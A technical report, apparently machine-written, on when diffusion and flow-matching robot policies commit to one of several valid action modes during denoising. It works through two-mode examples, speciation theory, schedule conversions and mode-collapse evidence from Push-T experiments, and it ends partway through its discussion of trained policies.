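# When a diffusion robot policy commits to one of several valid actions during denoising

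## Diffusion policies and the choice between valid actions

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that learns from recorded demonstrations. It starts with random noise and turns it into a short sequence of actions through a series of small corrections. The method comes from image generation. Much of its appeal in robotics comes from the fact that demonstrations can differ and still be valid. In the same scene, one person may go left and another right, and both succeed.

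Suppose a post stands between a robot's hand and its goal, and half of the demonstrations pass the post on the left and half on the right. Write the sideways movement as a = −1 for left and a = +1 for right, with the post at 0. Ordinary regression gives the network one output â per observation and penalises the squared distance between â and what the demonstrator did. The expected loss is

½(â + 1)² + ½(â − 1)² = â² + 1,

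which is smallest at â = 0. The network has then learned the average of the demonstrations perfectly, and the average drives the hand into the post. More demonstrations would not help, because they only pin the average down more exactly.

Roboticists call a distribution with several separate peaks multimodal. Here, a mode is a family of action sequences that share a strategy, such as going left. *NoMaD* (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for a mobile robot at a junction, where the policy should give a high probability to both the left and right turns and a low probability to anything that might end in a collision. When exploring unfamiliar buildings and grounds, its diffusion policy succeeded in 98% of trials, with 0.2 collisions per trial, while a network that predicts a single point estimate succeeded in 50%, with 1.0 collisions per trial. Averaging probably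 doesn't fully explain those collisions, because another baseline that predicted probabilities over discretised actions, and so could represent both turns, still collided 2.0 times per trial.

### From noise to an action chunk

The standard design comes from *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The network receives the latest camera images or measured object positions, along with the position of the robot's hand. From these observations it generates an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions generated together. For most of the paper's simulated tasks, the network took in two observations and put out sixteen actions. If each action is a target position on a table top, with two coordinates, a chunk is an array of 32 numbers. If each action were drawn independently instead, neighbouring actions could come from different modes, and the hand would jitter between the two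 routes around the post.

Training starts from a demonstrated chunk a and an array of Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, and mixes them:

x = √ᾱ · a + √(1−ᾱ) · ε.

The number ᾱ (read "alpha bar") is the signal share, the squared weight of the clean action in the mixture. At ᾱ = 0 the chunk x is pure noise and at ᾱ = 1 it is the demonstration itself. The network, written ε_θ, receives x, the noise level k and the observation o, and has to predict the noise that went in. In the notation of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, the loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over demonstrations, noise draws and noise levels:

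L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x, k, o)‖².

Rearranging the mixing formula converts a noise prediction ε̂ into an action prediction, â = (x − √(1−ᾱ)·ε̂) / √ᾱ.

This is a squared error again, so the network again learns an average. The difference is that the average now depends on the noisy chunk. For the post, with its two equally common actions at −1 and +1, the best possible prediction works out as

â = tanh( √ᾱ · x / (1−ᾱ) ).

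For a noisy value of x = 0.5, the formula gives â ≈ 0.05 at a signal share of 0.01, which is practically at the post. At a signal share of 0.9, it gives a value above 0.999, a clear pass on the right. Zhang and colleagues point out that where noisy chunks from different modes overlap, this averaging is not harmful in itself, provided that the predictions separate as the noise falls. A trained network only approximates the ideal formula, so whether it reproduces that separation has to be tested.

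To generate a chunk, the sampler draws an array of Gaussian noise, called the starting noise. The network estimates the noise in the array, the sampler removes part of the estimated noise, and the process repeats. Each pass through the network is one denoising step. Papers usually number the noise levels down from K to 0, but this report numbers steps in the order they run, so step 1 is the noisiest.

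The robot then executes part of the chunk, observes the scene again and generates a new chunk from new noise. In simulated Push-T, a block-pushing task, Chi and colleagues had the robot execute eight of the sixteen actions before replanning. *Controlling Action-Head Co-Adaptation to VLM Representation Anisotropy* (2026) follows the same official recipe, with 100 denoising steps per chunk.

Robot steps and denoising steps are therefore counted separately. A robot step is one action that the hand carries out. Denoising steps all happen inside the computer between two replannings, and each one adjusts all sixteen actions together, so denoising step 3 has no special connection with the third action. An episode of 300 robot steps needs 38 chunks, which at 100 denoising steps per chunk takes 3,800 passes through the network.

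The policy could in principle choose left or right anew in each of the 38 chunks, but its first few actions change what it observes next. Once the hand has started round the left of the post, the next observation shows it there, and the demonstrations that resemble this observation mostly continue on the left. The side the robot takes over a whole episode therefore depends on this feedback as well as on the sampler. Some implementations also carry information directly from one chunk to the next. *CleanDiffuser* (Dong, Yuan et al., 2024), a software library for diffusion-based decision-making, describes a warm start that adds a little noise to the previous output and runs only a few denoising steps. A chunk made this way skips the noisiest steps, so if those steps pick the mode, it should mostly keep the mode of the previous chunk.

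### Three ways to run the denoising

Stochastic sampling, known as DDPM after "denoising diffusion probabilistic models", adds fresh random noise at every step. Chi and colleagues write the update as

x_{k−1} = α · ( x_k − γ · ε_θ(o, x_k, k) + N(0, σ²I) ),

where the last term is a new Gaussian draw and the numbers α, γ and σ vary with the noise level k. Together they make up the noise schedule. In simulation Chi and colleagues ran 100 such steps on a "squared cosine" schedule, in which ᾱ roughly follows cos²(πk/2K). The signal share climbs slowly at first: about 0.02 after ten steps, about 0.15 after 25, and 0.5 only at the halfway point. Dong and colleagues give the continuous version of the rule, a stochastic differential equation that runs from noise to data:

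dx = [ f(t)·x − g²(t)·∇log q_t(x) ] dt + g(t) dw̄.

Here f and g come from the schedule, and w̄ is a random walk. The score, ∇log q_t(x), points towards more probable noisy chunks. It is approximately −ε_θ/√(1−ᾱ), so we can estimate it from the network's output, ε_θ.

Deterministic sampling drops the random walk and halves the weight of the score:

dx = [ f(t)·x − ½g²(t)·∇log q_t(x) ] dt.

The usual discrete version is DDIM, short for "denoising diffusion implicit models". One step computes the clean-action estimate â from the current chunk and mixes it again with the same predicted noise, at the next, higher signal share ᾱ′:

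x′ = √ᾱ′ · â + √(1−ᾱ′) · ε̂.

The sampler adds no randomness after the start, so the starting noise and the observation determine the finished chunk. It can also skip noise levels. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 levels and used DDIM on their physical robots, with 10 steps according to their main text and 16 according to their settings tables. Ten steps took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

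In theory, the two equations produce the same distribution of chunks at every noise level (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Hybrid Consistency Policy*). With a perfect network and fine enough steps, both samplers would therefore send the same fraction of chunks to the left. They differ in how an individual chunk gets there. Two DDIM runs from the same starting noise send the hand the same way, whereas two DDPM runs may not.

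Flow matching replaces the noise prediction with a velocity. In the rectified-flow variant, which Dong and colleagues include in their library, training connects a noise array and an action chunk by a straight line, x = (1−s)·ε + s·a, with s running from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity a − ε along that line, again under a squared error, so at small s it too predicts something close to an average over modes. Generation follows the learned velocity v_θ in small increments:

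x ← x + Δs · v_θ(x, s, o).

Like DDIM, the rule adds no noise during sampling. The squares of the two mixture weights no longer sum to one, but rescaling the mixture makes flow matching comparable with diffusion. The signal share at s is then s² / (s² + (1−s)²). With ten equal increments, the signal share reaches about 0.01 after the first, about 0.16 after the third and 0.5 after the fifth. Step 3 of 10 in such a flow policy therefore ends at about the same noise level as step 25 of 100 on the squared cosine schedule, so step numbers can't be compared directly across samplers or schedules.

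### Push-T and Avoiding

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In the first, Push-T, a round end-effector pushes a T-shaped block across a table until it covers a fixed target. The block and end-effector start in random positions, and the score is the share of the target that the block covers. Chi and colleagues adapted the task from an earlier benchmark, and it has since become a common test for diffusion policies. According to *A Single Diffusion-Policy Controller for Multi-Task Block Pushing with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026), block pushing is hard partly because its best solution is usually multimodal.

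Researchers have labelled the modes of Push-T in more than one way. Chi and colleagues illustrate a case where the pusher has to get underneath the block and can go round it on the left or the right, so the label is the side of approach. Zhang and colleagues instead set the T at 180° from its target orientation and label the modes by direction of rotation, clockwise or counterclockwise. They run each trained policy 50 times from that configuration and classify every run by the direction it attempted, whether or not it succeeded. They summarise the results with the total variation distance from an even split, ½·Σ|p(m) − 1/K| over the K modes, which for two modes ranges from 0 (perfectly balanced) to 0.5 (one mode only).

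Finding the denoising step at which a chunk commits to a side requires a label that is visible within that chunk. The side of approach may already be visible in the first chunk, but the direction of rotation describes a whole run of many chunks. The test must also hold the observation fixed at a moment when both strategies still work, because once the pusher rests against one face of the block, there may be only one sensible way to continue.

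Avoiding is simpler to label. It is one of the simulated tasks in D3IL, which *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) introduced to measure whether policies reproduce the variety in human demonstrations. A robot arm moves its tip at constant height from a fixed starting point to a finish line without touching any of six obstacles, and it has no object to push. The dataset contains 96 demonstrations, four for each of the 24 successful routes that Jia and colleagues count. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) uses the same data and adds unbalanced versions to test whether a policy can match an uneven mix of routes.

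To score a policy, Jia and colleagues run it many times, record the fraction π(β) of runs that take each route β, and compute an entropy,

H = −Σ π(β) · log₂₄ π(β).

The base of the logarithm is the number of routes, so H is 0 when every run takes the same route and 1 when all 24 are equally common. Zhao and colleagues also report entropy for Avoiding, along with a count of the "solution families" that appeared, but they use logarithms to base 2. A policy that divides its runs evenly among six of the 24 routes therefore scores 0.56 on H and 2.58 bits on their measure.

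Regression does better on this task than the example of the post suggests. Jia and colleagues tested two regression baselines, which necessarily scored zero entropy but succeeded in 67% and 83% of runs on average. The spread across six training runs is consistent with each network either always reaching the line or always crashing. Real demonstrations are seldom perfectly symmetrical, so a network that cannot represent two routes may still take a valid one.

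In Avoiding, a single run of the sampler selects at most the side on which the robot passes the next obstacle, not one of the 24 full routes. A demonstration lasts 77 robot steps on average. The chunk-predicting policies that Jia and colleagues tested generated three steps at a time, and those of Zhao and colleagues generated eight, so a route of average length takes at least ten chunks and passes several forks.

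### Where the choice comes from

In 2023, Chi and colleagues offered an intuition for how one network can produce several modes, based on two sources of randomness. The first is the starting noise, which helps determine which basin a sample falls into. A basin is a region from which denoising leads to the same kind of final action. The second is the noise that the stochastic sampler adds during denoising, which lets samples settle into basins and also move between them.

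The evidence in Diffusion Policy does not separate the effect of the starting noise from that of the noise added during denoising. Its figure of a pusher going around the T on both sides comes from simulation, where sampling was stochastic for 100 steps, so both sources of noise were present. The physical robots used DDIM, which has only the starting noise. If those robots would still go either way from the same observation, starting noise alone must be enough. The two samplers are equivalent in theory, at least for an ideal network, which also suggests that starting noise is enough.

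With DDIM, the starting noise determines the outcome before step 1, even though the network's first estimates of the clean action may be close to the average of both modes. With DDPM, the starting noise may not decide the outcome, because a Push-T chunk starts from 32 random numbers and the sampler draws roughly 3,200 more over the next 100 steps. Some of these later draws could move a chunk from the left basin to the right one, but others come too late, when the modes are already far apart relative to the remaining noise. The 2023 account gives no indication of when the draws stop being able to switch the chunk between basins.

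The hypothesis to test is that the early, noisy steps select the mode and the later steps refine the motion within it. Zhao and colleagues built a policy on this assumption. It samples stochastically through the high-noise range until the modes have branched, then jumps to the finished action in one deterministic step. For a stochastic sampler, the hypothesis can be tested by measuring the mode probability, which is the chance that a partly denoised chunk ends in a given mode when the remaining steps are rerun with fresh noise. If the hypothesis is correct, this probability should move close to 0 or 1 for nearly every chunk while the signal share is still low, and stay there.

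The prediction would fail if fresh noise late in denoising could still switch a chunk from one side to the other. It would also fail if the trained network sent almost every starting array to the same side. The mode probability would then be close to 0 or 1 even for pure noise, and there would be no choice to locate during denoising.

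## What theory predicts about the moment of commitment

A noisy chunk's mode probability for the right-hand mode, q, is the chance that a stochastic sampler starting from that chunk produces a finished chunk that passes the post on the right. Restarting the sampler many times from the same noisy chunk and measuring the share of finished chunks that pass on the right gives an estimate of q. If both routes are equally common, q should be close to ½ for a chunk that is still almost pure noise, and it is 0 or 1 for a finished chunk.

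The commitment step is the first step after which nearly all chunks have a mode probability above a stated threshold, for one mode or the other. The calculations below require 95% of chunks to have a mode probability of at least 0.95. The outcome is still not strictly final, because a chunk with q = 0.95 goes left one time in twenty. A single chunk can also pass the threshold and drop back, so the definition applies to a population of chunks and does not give the exact instant at which any one of them is settled.

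Papers on diffusion models also use two other events to mark when the choice happens. The first is a split in the density of the noisy chunks. At high noise, a histogram of their sideways positions has a single peak over the midpoint, which splits into two as the noise falls. The second is a change in the drift, the push that the sampler gives a chunk before adding fresh noise. Early in denoising, the drift returns a chunk near the midpoint to the midpoint. Later, the midpoint becomes unstable, and the drift pushes such a chunk away from it.

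Neither event determines where a given chunk will end up. Just after the histogram splits, its two peaks still overlap heavily, and later noise can move a chunk from one to the other. Once the midpoint is unstable, small displacements from it tend to grow, but fresh noise can still reverse them. Commitment should therefore come after both events, and we can calculate how much later.

### Two equally likely modes

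Suppose a Push-T chunk has 32 numbers and the demonstrations within each mode, left or right, are all identical. If each number in either mode lies 0.35 from the midpoint between the two modes, the distance from the midpoint to either mode is D = 0.35 × √32 ≈ 2. This distance is illustrative, not measured.

Let z be the noisy chunk's position along the line joining the modes, measured from their midpoint and positive towards the right. The other 31 directions contain only noise, which is the same for both modes, so only z is relevant to the choice. At signal share ᾱ, z has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1−ᾱ. Its mean is +√ᾱ·D for noised right-hand demonstrations and −√ᾱ·D for left-hand ones.

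The score along this line, which is the slope of the log-density, is

∂ log p/∂z = [ −z + √ᾱ·D · tanh( √ᾱ·D·z / (1−ᾱ) ) ] / (1−ᾱ).

Close to the midpoint, tanh(y) ≈ y, and the expression becomes

∂ log p/∂z ≈ z · [ ᾱD² − (1−ᾱ) ] / (1−ᾱ)².

While the bracket is negative, the density falls away on both sides of the midpoint and there is one peak. When the bracket turns positive, the midpoint becomes a dip between two peaks. This happens at

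ᾱ = 1/(1+D²) = 1/5 = 0.20.

The drift of the stochastic sampler contains the score plus an outward term, ½z. Noising shrinks the demonstration a little at each step while it adds noise, so a sampler that runs the process backwards has to stretch the chunk again. Up to a common factor, the drift near the midpoint is

z · { ½ + [ ᾱD² − (1−ᾱ) ] / (1−ᾱ)² }.

Setting the braces to zero and multiplying out gives ᾱ² + 2D²ᾱ − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is

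ᾱ = √(D⁴+1) − D² = √17 − 4 ≈ 0.12.

The outward term explains why the midpoint becomes unstable before the density has two peaks.

For the mode probability we need one more fact. With an exact score and sufficiently small steps, stochastic sampling is the noising process run in reverse. A noisy chunk and the finished chunk that comes out of it are then related exactly as a noised demonstration and its original are, and Bayes' rule gives the chance of ending on the right:

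q(z) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −2√ᾱ·D·z / (1−ᾱ) ) ).

At ᾱ = 0.20, a chunk at z = 0.5 has a 75% chance of finishing on the right, and a chunk at z = 0.89, the average position of noised right-hand demonstrations, has an 88% chance.

Now consider all chunks together. The side on which a noisy chunk lies matches its final mode with probability Φ(K), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

K = √ᾱ·D / √(1−ᾱ)

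is the distance from the midpoint to either mean, in standard deviations of the remaining noise. This gives about 68% at a signal share of 0.05, 84% at 0.20 and 98% at 0.50. When the histogram first splits, then, roughly one chunk in six will still finish on the side opposite to where it now lies.

The commitment step needs the spread of q across chunks as well as this average. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, work with the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), and show that for Gaussian classes these are themselves Gaussian. In the notation used here, chunks bound for the right have log-odds with mean 2K² and standard deviation 2K. Being 95% certain means log-odds beyond ±2.94. At the two-peak threshold only about a third of chunks pass that mark, and at a signal share of 0.50 about 90% do. For 95% of them to pass, K has to reach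 about 2.28, which corresponds to

ᾱ = K²/(K²+D²) ≈ 0.56.

The midpoint becomes unstable at 0.12, the density splits at 0.20, and the population commits, by this criterion, at 0.56. Under a laxer criterion of 95% average certainty, the population would commit at 0.40.

### The same noisy chunks under deterministic sampling

Deterministic sampling gives a different answer for the same two modes. Written out for z, one DDIM step from signal share ᾱ to a higher ᾱ′ is

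z′ = r·z + (√ᾱ′ − r·√ᾱ)·â, with r = √( (1−ᾱ′)/(1−ᾱ) ),

where â = D·tanh(√ᾱ·D·z/(1−ᾱ)) is the network's estimate of the clean action along the line. Both coefficients are positive, and â always has the same sign as z. A chunk that starts to the right of the midpoint therefore stays to the right, whatever the number or size of the steps. The starting noise decides the mode, and the mode probability is 0 or 1 before step 1.

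The two samplers nevertheless share the same distribution of noisy chunks at every noise level. At a signal share of 0.20, histograms of DDPM and DDIM chunks would look the same, with a single peak just flattening before it splits. However, 16% of the DDPM chunks will finish on the other side, while none of the DDIM chunks will.

A plot of noisy action chunks at successive denoising steps cannot show when the policy commits to an action, even if it clearly shows the modes separating. To find that out, a researcher has to rerun the sampler from intermediate chunks or know how much the starting noise already determines the result.

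Whether the midpoint is unstable at a given noise level also depends on the sampler. In the DDIM scaling with D = 2, the deterministic drift pushes chunks away from the midpoint at every noise level, because the score enters with half the weight and the outward term is always larger. Flow matching follows an equivalent deterministic path but scales the chunk differently, so the midpoint becomes unstable only at a signal share of about 0.04. This difference does not change where any chunk ends up, so drift instability seems a poor measure of commitment in robot policies, where samplers and scalings vary from paper to paper.

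### Converting between schedules

Only the ratio of signal to noise decides what a noisy chunk reveals about its mode. With the flow time written τ (the s of the earlier mixing formula), a flow chunk therefore matches a diffusion chunk when

ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) = ( τ/(1−τ) )².

In flow time, the means lie at ±τD and the noise has standard deviation 1−τ. The density therefore splits into two peaks when τD exceeds 1−τ, which happens past τ = 1/(1+D), here one third. The table gives the other levels, along with approximate positions on the 100-step squared cosine schedule.

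| Event, for D = 2 | Signal share ᾱ | Step of 100 | Flow time τ | Side matches final mode (DDPM) | Chunks at least 95% certain (DDPM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 14 | 0.19 | 68% | under 1% |
| Midpoint unstable (DDPM) | 0.12 | 23 | 0.27 | 77% | 12% |
| Density has two peaks | 0.20 | 30 | 0.33 | 84% | 33% |
| None | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 98% | 90% |
| Commitment | 0.56 | 55 | 0.53 | 99% | 95% |

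A flow policy with ten equal steps passes the two-peak threshold during step 4 and the commitment level during step 6. But such a policy normally adds no noise, so its chunks are committed long before that. The last two columns would apply only if a stochastic sampler finished denoising its noisy chunks.

### Speciation

Physicists who study image generators have worked on the same question since 2023, mostly for stochastic sampling. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analysed a dataset of two points, −1 and +1, and calculated when the midpoint becomes unstable. This happens when the square root of the signal share is √(√2−1) ≈ 0.64, so ᾱ ≈ 0.41, the value the drift formula above gives for D = 1. They argue that which point the sample reaches depends almost entirely on the noise near this time. Earlier fluctuations die out because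 the drift returns the sample to the midpoint, and later ones because it returns the sample to the nearer data point.

They also tested trained image models by starting the sampler late, from pure Gaussian noise at an intermediate noise level. In every dataset they tried, image quality stayed roughly constant as the start moved later, up to some point, and then deteriorated sharply. That supports the claim that the earliest steps contribute little, though image quality scores don't measure which class an image belongs to.

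In low dimensions, commitment is only loosely "near the critical time." With D = 1 and ᾱ = 0.41, the midpoint is already unstable, but the side a sample is on matches its final mode in only 80% of cases. By the 95% criterion, commitment comes at ᾱ ≈ 0.84.

The name "speciation" comes from Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, who compared the separation of classes with the divergence of species. They measure noise by a time t, with ᾱ = e^(−2t), so that large t means much noise. For data with two classes they place speciation where Λ·e^(−2t) = 1, or

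t = ½ log Λ,

with Λ the variance of the data along their most variable direction. The corresponding signal share is 1/Λ. For the two Push-T modes, Λ = D² = 4, and the formula gives 0.25, somewhat above the two-peak threshold of 0.20. The two agree when D is large.

To check the result, Biroli and colleagues ran a stochastic sampler to time t, cloned the sample, and continued the two copies with independent noise. If a sample at time t has probability q of ending in one of the two classes, its clones end in the same class with probability q² + (1−q)². For Gaussian classes, the average of this probability over samples rises from one half at high noise to one at the end, and the curves for different dimensions cross at about 0.775. The two-mode example reaches the same value at K = 1, where the density splits. Clones made at speciation time therefore still end in different classes more than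 a fifth of the time. Speciation time marks the middle of the transition, so a researcher who needs committed chunks would need to look later in denoising.

Biroli and colleagues describe a further transition, called collapse, in which the sample settles on one particular training example. In a robot policy, this would mean settling on one recorded chunk within the chosen mode. In their theory, the two transitions occur at separate times when the number of examples is exponentially large in the dimension. Robot datasets have few demonstrations near any one observation, so choosing a mode and settling on a recorded chunk may overlap.

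### Attribution and geometry

By 2026 theorists had begun to separate events that earlier work had treated as one. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defining speciation by attribution, as the moment a trajectory commits to a class, from defining it by geometry. The geometric definitions also differ from one another, since the main basin of the log-density can lose its convexity at one noise level and new stationary points can appear elsewhere at another. Between those two levels, several basins can exist while the original one is still intact.

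They add that all these times coincide for two equal Gaussians. This is consistent with the figures of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.56 because their statement concerns the limit of high dimension. As D grows, drift instability approaches ᾱ = 1/(2D²) and the splitting of the density approaches 1/D². On the time scale t, the two then differ by about ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35, which becomes negligible relative to t for images because t itself keeps growing. In the Push-T example, the midpoint becomes unstable at t ≈ 1.05, the density splits at 0.80, and commitment comes at 0.29. The whole transition therefore lasts about 0.76, nearly as long as the 0.80 that remains when the density splits.

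Other authors choose the definition that suits what they want to calculate. Lu and Tang (2026), in *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, define speciation by the curvature of the log-density, which they contrast with looking for new fixed points in the reverse drift. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the fixed-point approach. For the stochastic sampler in the worked example, the curvature definition gives 0.20 and the fixed-point definition gives 0.12.

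Achilli, Benedetti and colleagues (2026) come closest to defining a commitment step in *Theory of Speciation Transitions in Diffusion Models with General Class Structure*. They consider how well an ideal classifier could identify the class from the noisy sample. Speciation, by their definition, occurs when the average evidence for the correct class equals K times its fluctuation between samples, where K is an arbitrary constant that sets how strict the test is. In the two-mode example, the average is 2K² and the fluctuation is 2K, with K as defined above, so their K is the same quantity. K = 1 gives the two-peak threshold, K = 2 gives a signal share of 0.50, and the 95% criterion requires K = 2.28. Much of the apparent disagreement about when a sample commits comes from different choices of K.

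Handke and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by averaging the entropy of the mode probability over noisy samples. For two equal modes, this average starts at one bit and falls to zero during denoising. In the worked example, about half a bit remains when the density splits. The noise level at which the average changes fastest marks the transition, but it does not show how many chunks have yet to commit to a mode.

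### Where robot action chunks depart from the theory

The classical results assume high dimension, balanced classes and an exact score. A Push-T chunk has only 32 numbers, which are strongly correlated because neighbouring actions form a smooth path. Timing depends more on D, the distance between the modes, than on the number of coordinates. With D = 10, the density would split at a signal share of 0.01 and commitment would come at about 0.05. With D = 1, the split would come at 0.50 and commitment at 0.84. Predictions for a robot therefore need an estimate of D at the given observation, in the policy's normalised units.

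The transition is also not sharp in low dimension. Handke and colleagues show that under the usual noise schedule, which keeps the total variance roughly constant, the transition's width in t stays about the same as the dimension d grows, while its position shifts as ½ log d. The transition therefore looks abrupt only when d is large. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (Marta and Causin, 2026) doesn't rely on the high-dimensional limit. It treats speciation as a change in the peaks of the density, for data on curved spaces and with two classes of any weight. This change is a geometric event, so it doesn't identify the denoising step at which a policy commits.

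Real modes also have some width. If each number in a chunk varies within its mode with standard deviation 0.3, the effective noise variance increases by 0.09·ᾱ, and commitment in the worked example moves from 0.56 to 0.59. The shift is small as long as the modes are far apart relative to their width.

Unequal modes change the prediction more. Suppose four demonstrations in five go right and the rest go left. At pure noise, the probability of the right mode is then 0.8, and the log-odds gain a constant term, log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. With D = 2, the second peak appears at a signal share of about 0.36 instead of 0.20, some way to the left of the main peak, which never splits. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) describes the same contrast for two data points, with a continuous split under exact symmetry and a jump otherwise. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic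 Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the jump is the generic case and the symmetric split is the exception.

Making the modes unequal hardly changes when the policy commits. By the 95% criterion, it commits at about 0.54, compared with 0.56 for equal modes. But at that level, about 11% of the chunks bound for the left, the rarer route, are still undecided, compared with about 3% of those bound for the right. Counting only the total number of committed chunks could miss this difference.

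The simple definition of the commitment step fails when the demonstrations are extremely imbalanced. If 96% of them go right, every chunk starts above the 95% threshold before any denoising. As the noise falls, some chunks move towards the left and become uncertain. About 16% of chunks are uncertain at a signal share of 0.20, and certainty rises again later. The commitment step should then be the first step after which nearly all chunks stay certain.

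Under deterministic sampling, imbalance between the modes moves the dividing line in the starting noise. The left-hand mode must receive 20% of the starts, so the line falls at z = −0.84 and only starts below it end in that mode. A chunk that starts at −0.5 is left of the midpoint but already certain to end in the right-hand mode. When it crosses the midpoint during denoising, anyone tracking only which side it is on will record a change of mode that didn't happen.

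When modes are nested, a policy has several commitment steps, one for each choice. For example, a robot may be able to pass the post on either side, and on each side either closely or with a wide berth. If the distance from midpoint to mode is 2 for the side and 0.5 for the berth, the policy commits to a side at a signal share of 0.56 and to a berth at about 0.95, or steps 55 and 86 of 100 on the squared cosine schedule. Achilli and colleagues predict such successive times for any number of classes. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, analyse Gaussian mixtures arranged as a tree, in which a critical window is the range of noise levels that decides one feature. Garnier-Brun and colleagues extend the sequence to a continuous cascade for data with clusters at every scale. A policy's commitment step therefore means little unless it is clear which choice it refers to.

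Two modes can share the same mean. For example, the hand might go straight in one family of demonstrations and swerve left or right equally often in the other. The average chunk is the same in both, and only the spread differs. Achilli and colleagues find that such classes separate later in denoising, at t of order ¼ log N instead of ½ log N for dimension N. The signal share is then of order 1/√N instead of 1/N.

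The exact score is probably the hardest of the three assumptions to defend for a robot policy, because the training data include few examples near any observation and the network has to generalize from them. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, an error in the score shifts the speciation time, to first order, only through its component along the direction in which the modes separate. An error in how smoothly the hand moves would then not change the timing, but a small systematic bias to the right near the midpoint would. Garnier-Brun and colleagues similarly argue that score errors misplace probability mainly at the boundaries between classes. A network that smooths over such a boundary could also lose one of the modes altogether, which a shift in timing would not describe.

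### Computing the mode probability from demonstrations

For real demonstrations we don't have to assume Gaussian modes. Given a finite set of recorded chunks, the ideal denoiser has an exact formula and needs no training. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, use it as a robot policy. Leaving out an optional smoothing term and using the notation above, each recorded chunk a_i with observation o_i receives a weight

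w_i ∝ exp( −‖x − √ᾱ·a_i‖² / (2(1−ᾱ)) − ‖φ(o) − φ(o_i)‖² / (2h²) ),

scaled so that the weights sum to one. The first term favours recorded chunks that could plausibly have produced the noisy chunk x. The second favours recordings made in a similar situation, where φ turns an observation into a list of features and the bandwidth h sets how similar it has to be. The predicted clean chunk is the weighted average

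â = Σ w_i · a_i.

Jia, Zhang and Manchester (2026), in *Behavioral Denoising*, point out that these weights are a posterior distribution: w_i is the probability that the noisy chunk came from recording i, given the observation. If someone labels every recorded chunk with its mode, the mode probability follows by addition,

q_m(x, o) = Σ w_i over all recordings i in mode m.

This works at every noise level, for any number of modes and any imbalance between them. For nested modes, we can add up the same weights by side and then again by berth. With two recordings of equal weight, the sum reduces to the formula for q(z) in the worked example.

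At pure noise, the first term is the same for all recordings and only the observation matters, so q_m is the share of nearby demonstrations that follow mode m. If q_m is already 0.99 there, the policy has no real choice at that observation, which makes it a poor place to look for a commitment step.

To measure commitment, one would first draw recorded chunks according to their weights at pure noise, so that the noised chunks are sampled in the right proportions. One would then noise the drawn chunks to each level, compute q_m for each noised chunk, and find the level at which 95% of them have at least one q_m above 0.95. The calculation takes little compute. Mishra and Manchester generated a whole Push-T chunk in 0.083 seconds on a laptop processor, using 100 denoising steps and the 2,000 nearest recordings. Their noise schedule is the straight-line mixture with time reversed, so the flow-time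 formula is enough to convert their steps to signal share.

The sum equals the probability that a sampler ends in mode m only if the sampler is stochastic and uses this exact score. Mishra and Manchester sample deterministically, which according to Jia, Zhang and Manchester produces approximately one of the stored actions, with probability roughly proportional to that action's weight at pure noise. In that case the starting noise determines the outcome, and q_m at later steps describes only how ambiguous the noisy chunk looks.

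The bandwidth h also needs to be chosen carefully. If h is too large, the sum includes recordings made with the pusher in other positions, and it may show two modes where only one is feasible. If h is too small, a single recording dominates and q_m is near 0 or 1 from the start. A trained network makes the same trade-off implicitly but may not arrive at the same width, so agreement between the exact denoiser and a trained policy has to be checked on the task itself, as Mishra and Manchester began to do on Push-T.

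## Whether trained policies still have two modes to choose between

A policy can have a commitment step only if it still has more than one mode. If every starting noise leads the hand around the right side of the post, no denoising step decides the side. An exact score preserves every mode in the demonstrations, but trained networks often lose some of them, a failure known as mode collapse.

A collapsed policy can easily look as if it is choosing between two modes. Like those of a two-mode policy, its chunks start as noise centred on the midpoint, so half of them start on the left and drift to the right as the noise falls. With D = 2, as in the worked example, 84% of them are on the right at a signal share of 0.20 and 98% at 0.50. In a policy with two equal modes, the same percentages of chunks are on the side where they will finish. Someone who plotted only this statistic would get the same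 curve for both policies, and could report a commitment step for a policy that had only one mode.

### The Push-T rollouts of 2023

People expect diffusion policies to keep several modes in large part because of a figure in Diffusion Policy that shows the pusher going around the T on both sides. Chi and colleagues ran their best-performing checkpoint repeatedly from the same state, for 40 robot steps each time. The policy kept to one route within each rollout, and they describe the two routes as equally likely.

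The figure also compares three older methods. LSTM-GMM, a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions, favoured one side, and so did IBC (implicit behavioral cloning), which searches for actions with low learned energy. BET, a transformer that picks a cluster of similar actions, then adds a correction, did not settle on a side. Chi and colleagues attribute this to its successive actions being inconsistent with each other.

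The rollouts show that a diffusion policy can produce both approaches from one state, even in a scene that no demonstration covered explicitly. They are weaker evidence of how common this is, because Chi and colleagues don't report how many rollouts took each approach and the figure shows only one checkpoint.

### Ten policies trained on mirrored demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues counted the rollouts in each direction in their Push-T test with the T turned by 180°. They had 206 demonstrations, and half of every training batch consisted of mirror images of the other half. They trained ten policies from different random seeds and ran each 50 times.

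On average, a policy turned the block in its preferred direction in 97.6% of its rollouts. Eight of the ten policies always did, and the other two produced all 12 exceptions among the 500 rollouts. The preferred direction differed between seeds, so a shared bias in the scene or the data is an unlikely cause. Zhang and colleagues report that 43.1% of the Push-T demonstrations go one way and 56.9% go the other. That split is hard to reconcile with exact mirroring, but it is too mild to explain the result.

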